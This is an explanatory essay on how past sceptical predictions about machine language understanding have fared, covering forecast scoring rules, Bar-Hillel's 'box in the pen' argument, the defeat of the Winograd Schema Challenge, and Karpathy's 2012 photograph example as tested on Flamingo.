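# Have sceptics underestimated progress in machine language understanding? How past predictions about AI have fared and how to score them

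## What sceptics have predicted, and what would make a prediction wrong

Since the 1960s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and critics of the field have named tasks in language and vision that they predicted computers would not manage soon, or would not manage with the methods of the day. A sceptic here means someone who made a prediction of this kind, so the same researcher can be a sceptic about self-driving cars and an optimist about translation. Computers now do many of the named tasks, but they still do some of them badly, and optimists have repeatedly been wrong too.

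Critics usually accuse the sceptics of making the same mistake repeatedly. In *Where AI predictions go wrong*, a Vox article reposted by the website Portside, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) wrote that she kept hearing sceptics name some straightforward task that language models would never do because it requires "true intelligence". "Like clockwork", someone would then get a model to do it, years or sometimes months later. Her example is programming. Experts used to tell her that nobody could ever use deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) for it, and by 2024 it was among the strongest skills of language models. Piper thinks both camps are "wildly overconfident" and calls the sceptics' record "decidedly mixed". But she bases this on her impression from six years of reporting, and she doesn't list the claims or count how many held up. Such an impression may be skewed,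 because people tend to remember the confident failures.

*Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, gives earlier examples. Its author guesses that hardly anyone in 1974 would have thought a machine could play chess without intelligence. Once IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the human champion, chess became "just a game", and when IBM's Watson won at the quiz show Jeopardy!, people dismissed that as a parlour trick. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) raised a related worry about researchers' own reporting and urged caution in describing how language systems fail.

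Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, is harsher. He sorts what he calls denialism into three genres: articles that call chatbots incompetent, articles that call them "stochastic parrots" (programs that string words together by probability, without understanding), and articles that predict little effect on the economy. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender replies that "denialism" is a way to dismiss opponents without considering their arguments. The claims in each genre need different evidence. A test can show that a chatbot translates well, but not whether it understands what it translates or what next year's productivity figures will be.

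### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set at random, and run it over an enormous collection of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the program's probabilities with what actually came next, then slightly adjusts the parameters to make that continuation more probable. The procedure contains no lessons in grammar, geography or arithmetic, but a program has to reproduce a fair amount of all three to predict text well.

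After this first stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on answers that people wrote, on people's ratings of its answers, and more recently by trial and error on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) contrasts the old picture of text predictors prone to basic errors in mathematics with newer models that have had this trial-and-error training. An amateur used one of OpenAI's newer models to solve a sixty-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. "Language model" therefore covers more in 2026 than it did in 2020, which matters a good deal when someone revisits a prediction from 2020.

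Scaling means enlarging the network, adding text and spending more computing on training while keeping the recipe roughly the same. According to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute describe the field's mantra as "Scale is all you need". On average, a model's predictions of the next piece of text improve fairly smoothly with scale. But *Against LLM Reductionism* cites evidence of phase changes, points at which more computing, data or parameters suddenly make a model capable of new tasks. This makes forecasting harder for both sceptics and optimists, and Piper concludes that people who do not know which problems larger models will solve cannot set firm limits on them or make firm promises about them.

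### Three kinds of sceptical claim

A hypothetical exam has two hundred questions about unpublished short stories, and two teachers mark it. The exam is a small benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Three invented critics comment on it in January 2020.

Anna claims that no computer program will score 90 per cent before the end of 2024. This is a dated forecast, a claim that something will or will not happen by a stated time. Ben claims that training larger language models on more text will never produce a program that scores 90 per cent. This is a method claim, a claim that a named approach will not produce a named ability. Carla claims that such a program does not understand the stories, whatever it scores. This is a verdict about understanding.

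If a model scores 93 per cent in June 2024, Anna is wrong. Had the same model come out in February 2025, she would have been right by a few weeks. Whether Ben is wrong depends on how the developers built the model. If they used the recipe of 2020 with more of everything, he is wrong too. If they added trial-and-error training, or software that lets the model search and reread, he can reply that the additions produced the score, and somebody would have to test a model without them to find out. No run of failures could prove his undated "never" right, because a larger model might always follow. The score doesn't count against Carla, because she set scores aside at the start. To change her mind, an opponent needs evidence about how the program reaches its answers, or an argument about what the word "understand" means. All of this assumes that the score is free of contamination (test items in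 the training data) and of shortcuts (patterns in the items that give away the answer).

Real sceptics make the same kinds of claim, often several at once. Piper's article attributes a method claim to Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and the psychologist Gary Marcus. They argue that weak logical reasoning and invented facts are not vanishing with scale, and that spending billions more on current methods will probably not produce fully general intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker has given up a forecast, admitting that recent models refuted his intuitions about what a huge trained network could do. He keeps his verdict that the main goal of human language competence is "expressing and perceiving intentions", not extrapolating text. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell similarly lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad among AI's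 successes but denies that apparent understanding of language amounts to understanding as humans have it.

People can even agree on a test's result and disagree about what it shows. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) describes such a disagreement among people who believe that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Some infer that the models show signs of thinking. Others reply with the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who produces fluent Chinese answers by following rules, without understanding them.

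The phrase in Piper's complaint, that a task requires "true intelligence", combines a verdict with a forecast. The argument is that the task requires understanding, that models have none, and that models will therefore fail at it. When a model succeeds, one of the two premises must be false, but the success alone doesn't show which. Most people who watched Deep Blue gave up the first premise and decided that chess had never required understanding. The sceptics' critics would give up the second. Giving up the first premise is a legitimate reply once, but a sceptic is no longer making predictions if he or she does it after every success and never names in advance a task that would change his or her mind.

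One result can test several parts of a prediction. In October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the mathematician Terence Tao expected no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, before 2050, and thought that it would take a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that mechanically checks each logical step. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that within a day the Lean community had confirmed that the code proves the original statement without hidden assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the check. If the proof stands, Tao's date was off by more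 than two decades. His remark about a new kind of AI looks wrong too, unless the Claude of 2026 counts as new. Tao said afterwards, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", but that comment is about what people understand, and it could be true even if the proof is correct. These judgements are tentative because the newspaper column only paraphrases his forecast.

Many claims that people count as failed predictions only described AI at the time. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that current AI was "about the level of a contest problem". *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) calls this obsolete by May, but it may have been accurate in January. LeCun also described the present when he responded to the Riemann announcement. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that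 he pointed out that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. One reader retorted that he sounded like people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". But LeCun made no claim about what AI would be able to do by a given date, so later progress cannot prove him wrong.

### Resolution criteria and scores

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule set in advance for deciding whether it came true. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu reviewed the claims of Zitron, a widely cited AI critic, and found that after a certain point most were either impossible to falsify or not yet due. For example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but Luu notes that a defender could still insist that the company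 is dying and has not died yet.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the terms of a $256 bet. One side wins if a flawed Lean proof passes an automatic checker called Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and the flaw still takes at least 48 hours to come to light. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) reviews his own predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*. On 1 January 2018 he made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

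Forecasters who state probabilities also need a way to grade answers such as "10 per cent". Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would stop weather forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing something they didn't believe to get a better score. The Brier score, in its common modern form, is (*p* − *x*)² averaged over many forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for both outcomes, so his figures are twice as large.) The log score is −ln(probability given to what happened). It also starts at zero but has no upper limit, so a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Developers train language models with the same formula, applied to the next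 piece of text.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 40 per cent. Lower scores are better.

| | Says 10% | Says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens: Brier score | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Event happens: log score | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Event does not happen: Brier score | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Event does not happen: log score | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Both formulas are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. If she believes *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 40 per cent can expect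 a score of 0.24 by saying so and a worse 0.33 by saying 10 per cent. The plain distance between *p* and *x* is not a proper rule, though it looks just as reasonable, because the same person would do best under it by stating zero.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events given a 10 per cent chance, for example, should happen about a tenth of the time. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but the probabilities they gave were too high. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but of little use to someone planning for a particular day.

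No single event can establish any of this. If 10 per cent was the right figure, the forecaster who stated it still loses to her rival, who said 40 per cent, one time in ten. The event is some evidence for the rival's forecast, because it was four times as probable on that forecast as on hers, and the gap between their log scores, 1.39, is the natural logarithm of 4. But each similar event that fails to happen favours her by 0.9 to 0.6, so four of those in a row outweigh the one that happened. Over a long run, their average Brier scores separate. Where 10 per cent is right, she averages 0.09 against her rival's 0.18, and where 40 per cent is right, 0.33 against 0.24. Such runs take longer to collect for AI than for rain, because one new model can settle a dozen questions in the same week, and those dozen outcomes then count for little more than one.

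## Ambiguous sentences: Bar-Hillel's pen and the Winograd Schema Challenge

Sceptics seldom state probabilities that can be scored this way. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, gave an argument instead, so readers can check which of its steps failed. By his own account, he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation in June 1952. By the end of 1958 he counted the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers, spending about three million dollars a year. In his survey of their work, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he urged them to give up a goal that many still pursued.

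The goal was for machines to translate as well as an experienced translator, with no human editor. Bar-Hillel believed he had "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that this was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He wanted researchers to build systems in which a machine drafts the translation and a person corrects it.

### The box in the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to Bar-Hillel's survey, uses "The box was in the pen" as its main example. In the story, a boy called Little John has been looking for his toy box and is happy to find it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the enclosure, although every reader with enough English does so automatically.

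Bar-Hillel began by denying that a computer could settle the meaning from the neighbouring words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start research on machine translation, had suggested that an ambiguous word's meaning would be clear if one looked at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel accepted this only for intelligent readers, because writers write for them.

He argued that human readers resolve the ambiguity by using their knowledge of sizes. A toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen. Neither the story nor any dictionary or translation program of the time contained this information.

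His colleagues usually answered that someone should give the computer this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he called this requirement "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite, because they infer new ones whenever they need them. If they know that a room contains exactly eight chairs, they also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He accepted that a machine might one day draw such inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for how.

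Bar-Hillel's final step was to generalise from this sentence to all translation. He admitted that he had "no idea" how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they occur sometimes, a machine translation would need a human editor to be as good as a qualified translator's. This doesn't follow, because his standard, as he explained in the main survey, was the average output of qualified translators, who also make mistakes. A program that misread one "pen" per article could meet that standard if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere. His argument therefore depends on how common such sentences are, which he did not know.

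His contemporaries attacked the example itself. Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit answered an earlier version of the argument in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959), complaining that English speakers do not understand the sentence either. Her evidence was a small experiment that F. H. Ellis describes in *Human Translateability Test* (1959). Ellis read eight people the sentence without its story, along with a companion, "The inkstand was in the pen". They thought he was joking, or asked whether he meant a pig-pen or a penitentiary. After hearing the whole story about John, all eight said "play-pen", although the pig-pen came up again in later discussion, in case John lived on a farm. This result supports Bar-Hillel more than Masterman, since he had always presented the sentence with its story.

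Masterman also wanted any counter-example to come from a real text, with at least a page of its context, and to pass a comprehension test with ordinary speakers. She noticed that Bar-Hillel's sentences were reversals of common ones, in this case "The pen is in the box". Bar-Hillel had used the same device against programs that choose a word's meaning from the words around it. Such a program, if it correctly translates "pen" into French as "plume" in "The pen was in the inkstand", will wrongly do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words but need different translations of "pen", so a program that ignores word order must get one of them wrong.

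### How translation programs handle the sentence

In *You, human*, Michael Farrell (2024) had three systems translate the story into Italian. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated "pen" as "penna", the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL used "recinto", an enclosure of the kind that holds sheep. On the plain wording of Bar-Hillel's claim, the latter two did what he said no program could do. However, he had made an exception for arbitrary procedures that would fail on the next example, and a program that picked one of the two senses at random would be right half the time. Farrell doesn't believe that the two systems know anything about sizes. One sentence cannot settle whether they do, but a few dozen reversed pairs could. The result is also two years old, and a newer chatbot may well avoid GPT-4's mistake.

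Larger tests show how hard sentences of this type remained. For *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote 1,200 test items, each with an ambiguous sentence and two contrasting translations. The translation systems of the day preferred the sensible translation 60.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (2023), a web page whose author has rerun such tests since 2016, records steady improvement, but in March 2023 the best public systems still got plenty of easy sentences wrong. Sixty years after Bar-Hillel wrote, then, translation programs still handled this kind of ambiguity much worse than human readers. His "altogether" is much harder to defend, and he did not soften it in Bar-Hillel (1962), where he described himself as one of a growing minority who were "quite certain" that autonomous machine translation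 would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even for scientific texts.

Bar-Hillel's dismissal of the encyclopedia is the step in his argument that has aged worst, because he assumed people would supply the facts. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) agrees that this would take an impractical amount of knowledge, and proposes that programs learn from large amounts of ordinary text instead. Developers of language models have since done this on an enormous scale. Weaver's suggestion looks better as a result, since a language model uses the words on either side of an ambiguous word and has to learn whatever it needs to know about boxes and pens from other texts.

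Bar-Hillel had considered and rejected statistics, warning developers to "never let the machine make decisions by itself on purely frequential reasons". He reasoned that a program with 95 per cent accuracy would produce smooth sentences, with few clues to show readers which 5 per cent was wrong. Farrell's second test produced a mistake of this kind, which a reader who knows no Italian could not detect. He asked for an English version of an Italian sentence saying that "Brian di Nazareth" is a film of 1979. Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 all missed the correct title, *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, and GPT-4 did so on several attempts.

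Farrell concludes from such failures that Bar-Hillel is "still right", and that if so, no language model will ever be large enough. The film title is weak support for that claim about the method, because Bar-Hillel's argument was about inferences that nobody could write down in advance, while anyone can look up the English title of an Italian release.

### Twin sentences

Fifty years after Bar-Hillel, the computer scientist Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto turned the idea of near-identical sentences with different answers into a test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. Two of the paper's five authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had designed the challenge with Levesque, and much of the paper reviews their own mistake.

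The name comes from a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis of 1972. One is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The other has "advocated" in place of "feared". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in one case and the demonstrators in the other, apparently because they know why a council might refuse a permit. Levesque called a pair of this kind a Winograd schema and set six conditions:

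1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
4. Simple limits on which words can go together do not give the answer. This rules out a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant.
5. The frequency with which words occur together does not give the answer either. This rules out a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" is going fast or slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
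6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily, ideally without noticing the ambiguity.

The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [small/large]". "It" refers to the trophy if the last word is "large" and to the suitcase if it is "small". As with the pen, people seem to use what they know about sizes to choose the right meaning. The examiner picks one of the two sentences at random and asks, for example, what is too large.

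The pairing matters because pronouns often refer to the nearest noun before them, so a program could score well on ordinary text by always choosing that noun. Here the nearest noun is "suitcase" in both sentences. The rule is right for "small" and wrong for "large", and because the examiner picks at random, it scores 50 per cent on average, the same as guessing. So does any other rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the subject of the sentence".

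Levesque wanted a replacement for the Turing test that would be easy to mark and hard to cheat. Interest grew, according to the website Commonsense Reasoning, after the chatbot Eugene Goostman persuaded 30 per cent of its judges in 2014 that it was human. But good schemas were scarce. In the summer of 2010 Davis worked on them for an hour a day and produced about three an hour. One promising pair began "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and went on to call "them" either foolish or worthless. He gave up on it because "foolish mistake" is such a common phrase that it gives the answer away. WSC273, the collection most researchers use, has only 273 sentences.

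### From 58 to 90 per cent in three years

The challenge ran as a competition only once, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2016. The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program close to human accuracy. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) puts human accuracy at 92 to 96 per cent. Six programs entered. The first round had 60 pronoun problems without twins, and the best program got 58 per cent right. Most of the others relied on facts their developers had put in for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. Nuance withdrew the prize in 2018.

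| Date | Program | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six competition entries | 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | Rules plus a search for relevant facts | WSC273 | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model without extra training | WSC273 | 63.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a larger language model, with extra training on pronouns | WSC273 | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with extra training on similar sentences | WSC273 | 90.1% |
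| 2020 | GPT-3, a much larger language model, without extra training | WSC273 | 88.3% |

These figures, which Kocijan and colleagues compiled, are close to human scores. In one study that used about half of the same collection, people answered 92.1 per cent of the questions correctly.

The older programs failed mainly because they lacked knowledge, as Bar-Hillel would have expected. One reasoning program from 2019 solved 84.2 per cent of an expanded version of the collection when its developer prepared the sentences and background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared them. Language models made this preparation unnecessary, so no one has to write down facts such as that large things do not fit into small ones. In a common method, the researcher replaces "it" with each candidate in turn and uses the model to calculate which version is more probable.

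### Who expected the test to fall

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern presented the schemas as an alternative to the Turing test. They thought that a program that passed would have a fair amount of commonsense knowledge and be able to reason with it, and that researchers could then build machines for tasks that people had considered unique to human intelligence. Their view rested on the sceptical assumption that programs without common sense would not pass.

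Others doubted the assumption from the start. On 5 February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to Davis that the challenge would spawn "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". That April, Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work out how to do it. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier remarked that challenges usually get solved, and asked whether the designers would then believe the program was intelligent. In 2015 Dan Weld argued that researchers would find ways to game any narrow test without making real progress.

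Kocijan and colleagues report all this and conclude that the doubters were right. Hovy's forecast came true almost literally, because Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the program that scored 72.5 per cent. But none of the four doubters gave a date, so their forecasts could hardly have been proved wrong before a program beat the test. Kocijan and colleagues also chose these warnings after the event, and they don't say how many other researchers expected something else.

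In his email, Hofstadter correctly forecast that programs would pass. He was less accurate about how, since he expected engineers to find tricks for "this very narrow type of linguistic disambiguation problem". Extra training on similar sentences arguably fits that description, but GPT-3 doesn't, because it had no special preparation for schemas. The scores don't settle whether his verdict about understanding was right, just as the exam score didn't settle Carla's.

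These critics doubted that machines would soon understand language, so they did not trust a test that machines might pass without that understanding.

### Objections to the 90 per cent

In a 2018 study that the designers discuss, Trichelair and colleagues asked people to find sentences in WSC273 that break the rule about word frequency. They found 37. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house in a storm and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Texts often mention repairs together with roofs, but not with trees.

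The 37 easy sentences weaken the collection, but they explain little of the result. The program's score of 90.1 per cent is 246 correct answers out of 273. Even if it got all 37 easy sentences right by association alone, it still got 209 of the other 236 right, or 88.6 per cent.

Elazar and colleagues (2021) went further, blaming lax scoring, remaining flaws in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. When they corrected for these, existing models performed significantly worse.

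The usual scoring gives a point for each sentence, which is lax because the test is designed around pairs. A stricter rule gives a point only if a program gets both sentences in a pair right. If a program answers 90 per cent of the sentences in 100 pairs correctly, its 20 errors could fall in as few as ten pairs or as many as 20, so it gets between 80 and 90 per cent of the pairs right. More generally, a score of *a* on single sentences, where *a* is at least one half, means a pair score between 2*a* − 1 and *a*.

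Pair scores also show what kind of mistake a program makes. The two sentences in a pair always have different right answers, so a program that gets only one right has given the same answer to both, and the changed word did not affect its choice. The nearest-noun rule always does this, so it scores 50 per cent on single sentences and zero on pairs. Random guessing gets 25 per cent of pairs. People who get 92 per cent of single sentences right would get between 84 and 92 per cent of pairs, so it would be unfair to compare a model's pair score with the usual human figure for single sentences.

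Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's criticism concerned models with extra training on tasks like this one, and did not cover later successes by models without such training, such as GPT-3. But GPT-3's score may reflect contamination, because the schemas had been on the web for years when OpenAI trained it, and researchers had quoted the trophy sentence in hundreds of articles.

Some evidence suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for the high scores in 2019. A test called WNLI uses schemas that Davis and his colleagues had not released before. The program that scored 90.1 per cent on WSC273 scored 85.6 per cent on WNLI, and Kocijan's earlier program did slightly better on WNLI than on WSC273 (74.7 against 72.5 per cent). WNLI has only 145 test items, so differences of this size could be due to chance. People score 96.1 per cent on it, so there was still a real gap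 between the programs and people.

Results on the same test depended heavily on the form of the question. In the test's original form, a program reads a schema sentence and a second one, such as "The demonstrators feared violence", and decides whether the second follows from the first. In 2018, programs built on BERT did no better at this than always giving the most common answer. The next year, researchers reached 89 per cent after turning the items back into choices between two nouns. A person who understands the sentence about the permit can answer the question in either form, so the effect of the form is stronger evidence against the early models than the presence of a few easy sentences in the collection.

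### The designers' four lessons

The first of four lessons that Kocijan and colleagues draw is a warning about proxy problems, tasks that researchers study because success is supposed to show something larger. Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande as a harder successor to the original challenge, and its history supports the warning. They paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then trained many simple classifiers and discarded items that more than three-quarters of the classifiers could solve. The best score on WinoGrande rose from 79.1 per cent at its release to 91.3 per cent by 2021, compared with 94 per cent for humans. But the designers of the original challenge saw little progress in commonsense reasoning over the same period.

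WinoGrande was a flawed proxy, however. In one item, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths "were square", so the answer is already in the sentence. The filter often removed only one of a pair of twins, and by the designers' count 56 per cent of the remaining items had no twin. High scores on such items are weak evidence for or against common sense. The judgement that common sense had barely advanced rests mostly on mistakes the designers had seen language models, robots and vision systems make by 2022.

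The second lesson is that researchers should not assume a machine must do a task the way people do. Bar-Hillel assumed this about sizes and pens, and the challenge's designers assumed it about trophies and suitcases. But the programs that passed may have found patterns in text that substitute for knowledge about sizes, or they may have acquired some of that knowledge from text. The designers lean towards patterns, but cautiously. They write that there is "little evidence" that such models can do commonsense reasoning "consistently well", which is compatible with models doing it some of the time.

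One way to separate the two explanations is to test the same knowledge in a different task. Emelin and Sennrich (2021) did this with translation, Bar-Hillel's original subject. Their examples include "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made." In German the rake is masculine and the shovel feminine, so a translator must decide which tool was badly made before choosing between "er" and "sie". Existing translation systems did poorly, and they erred more often towards the masculine. These were not the models that had passed the Winograd test, so the result shows only that translation software still lacked this ability.

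The designers also want test sets to cover as much as possible of what they are meant to test. Their own schemas deal with space, physical objects and social life. Only one schema involves what people know about other people's beliefs, and the set includes very little about farming or crafts such as knitting. These gaps are a fair criticism of a test of general common sense, but they don't explain the high scores. The designers think language models would probably solve schemas on the missing subjects too.

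Their last lesson is that easily marked tests are often inconclusive. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs should have to explain their choice of noun. The designers left this out because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Later researchers collected correct and incorrect explanations for the schemas and asked models to tell them apart. As of 2022, models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. Kocijan and colleagues now favour free answers to questions about long documents, or an examiner who keeps probing.

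These lessons are based on results from models of 2022 or earlier, and newer models may no longer fail in some of these ways. A test of newer models would need schemas they cannot have seen, altered versions of old ones, and a pair score for people as well as programs. Such a test could use the 60 additional schemas that Davis wrote for the competition in autumn 2015 and had still not published in 2022.

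## Explaining a photograph: Karpathy's 2012 example

Bar-Hillel's pen and Levesque's suitcase tested what a program knows about the physical world, but only through sentences. Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument from a photograph in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, a blog post of 22 October 2012. He was then a doctoral student at Stanford, working on neural networks for vision and language, and later ran AI at the carmaker Tesla, according to his Stanford web page. Karpathy (2012) called the photograph funny but said it made him sad about the outlook for AI.

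Pete Souza took the photograph on 9 August 2010. According to the caption reproduced in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024), it shows a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. Marvin Nicholson, President Obama's trip director, is weighing himself. Obama, behind him, has put a toe on the scale, and people in the background are laughing.

### What a viewer has to work out

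Karpathy listed what people infer in the half second before they laugh. They notice three mirrors and realise that some of the people are only reflections. They recognise Obama from the few pixels of his face, helped by his suit and the suits around him. The scale is a handful of white pixels that blend into the background, and viewers identify it mostly from the man's pose and from knowing how people use scales. They also see that Obama's foot is on top of the scale, a fact about the three-dimensional room that the position of his leg in the flat image doesn't settle.

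Next they need some physics. A scale measures the force on it, so a foot pressing down raises the reading above the man's weight.

Most of the joke depends on what the people in the picture know. Nicholson can't see behind himself and probably won't feel a slight push. People are self-conscious about their weight, so in a few seconds the reading will confuse him. The onlookers find his confusion funny before it happens, so the viewer is reasoning about what some people expect another person to think. Karpathy called this "frighteningly meta". The prank is also a little funnier because the prankster is the president, and viewers know how people of that rank usually behave.

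A person can get the joke without all these steps. Karpathy himself placed the scene in a hallway, and someone who overlooks the mirrors will still laugh. He didn't say which or how many inferences a computer would have to make, so his example has no resolution criterion.

### "Very, very far"

Karpathy gave no date either, and he did not say that computers would never understand the picture. He wrote "really, really far away" in his title and "very, very far" in the last paragraph, and in between he called the road ahead "long, uncertain and unclear".

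Karpathy disagreed with people who argued that researchers only needed many more images, videos and perhaps texts, plus a clever learning algorithm. He thought this approach lacked "many crucial pieces of the puzzle". He expected getting the right training data in the right form to be as much of a problem as making the inferences, and he asked how anyone would even begin to gather data on how a scale works.

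He also guessed that computers "may" need embodiment, meaning a body or some other way to act in the world. In the same sentence he made the stronger claim that the "only way" to build computers that interpret scenes as people do was to give them years of structured experience, the ability to interact with the world, and a learning architecture that he could barely imagine.

His description of the field in 2012 was fair. Researchers tested vision programs on tasks such as ImageNet, in which a program assigns one label to a whole picture. That autumn a deep neural network won the yearly ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4 per cent. The next two teams had error rates of 26.2 and 26.8 per cent. Karpathy's post mentions ImageNet but not this result. In a timeline for the research group AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa estimates that programs took more than 14 years to reach a beginner's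 level at such labelling, in 2012, and three more to become superhuman.

The ImageNet result did not soon lead to a program that could explain the photograph, though an optimist could have expected it to. A program can label a picture "scale" without any information about why people are laughing. FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI* dates the next step, programs that write whole captions, to the end of 2014, when several laboratories published such systems almost simultaneously, and Karpathy was one of the researchers.

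### Flamingo and GPT-4 with vision

The first well-known attempt at the photograph itself used Flamingo, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (*Flamingo*, 2022) built it from two networks they had trained separately. One turns a picture into a grid of numerical features, and the other is Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. A small connecting network condenses the features into 64 items, which new layers inside the language model use whenever it predicts the next piece of text. The team left both original networks unchanged and trained only the connecting network and the new layers, on text from the web that came with pictures or videos. The full model has 80 billion parameters, and about half a per cent of them are in the network that processes the picture.

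Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks when given only 32 examples of each task. Some of the answers the team selected for publication come close to Karpathy's list. The model explained that an elephant in the back of a truck is odd because people don't usually transport elephants that way, and it described a video as showing a dachshund puppy on a scale.

In May 2022 Roman Ring, one of the Flamingo researchers, posted a dialogue in which the model answered questions about the Obama photograph. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Karpathy called the dialogue "not exactly convincing, but cute", because some answers were wrong or imprecise and the questions had steered the model heavily. He couldn't tell whether Flamingo got the joke, but he thought it was "clearly on track to" do so.

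The complaint about steering is serious because a question can give away part of the answer. Asking what the man behind is doing with his foot already points to the joke. Alayrac and colleagues document a related weakness in Flamingo, which sometimes gave answers that were plausible from the question alone but wrong for the picture. When they asked whom a person in a picture was texting, which the picture didn't show, it answered "The driver."

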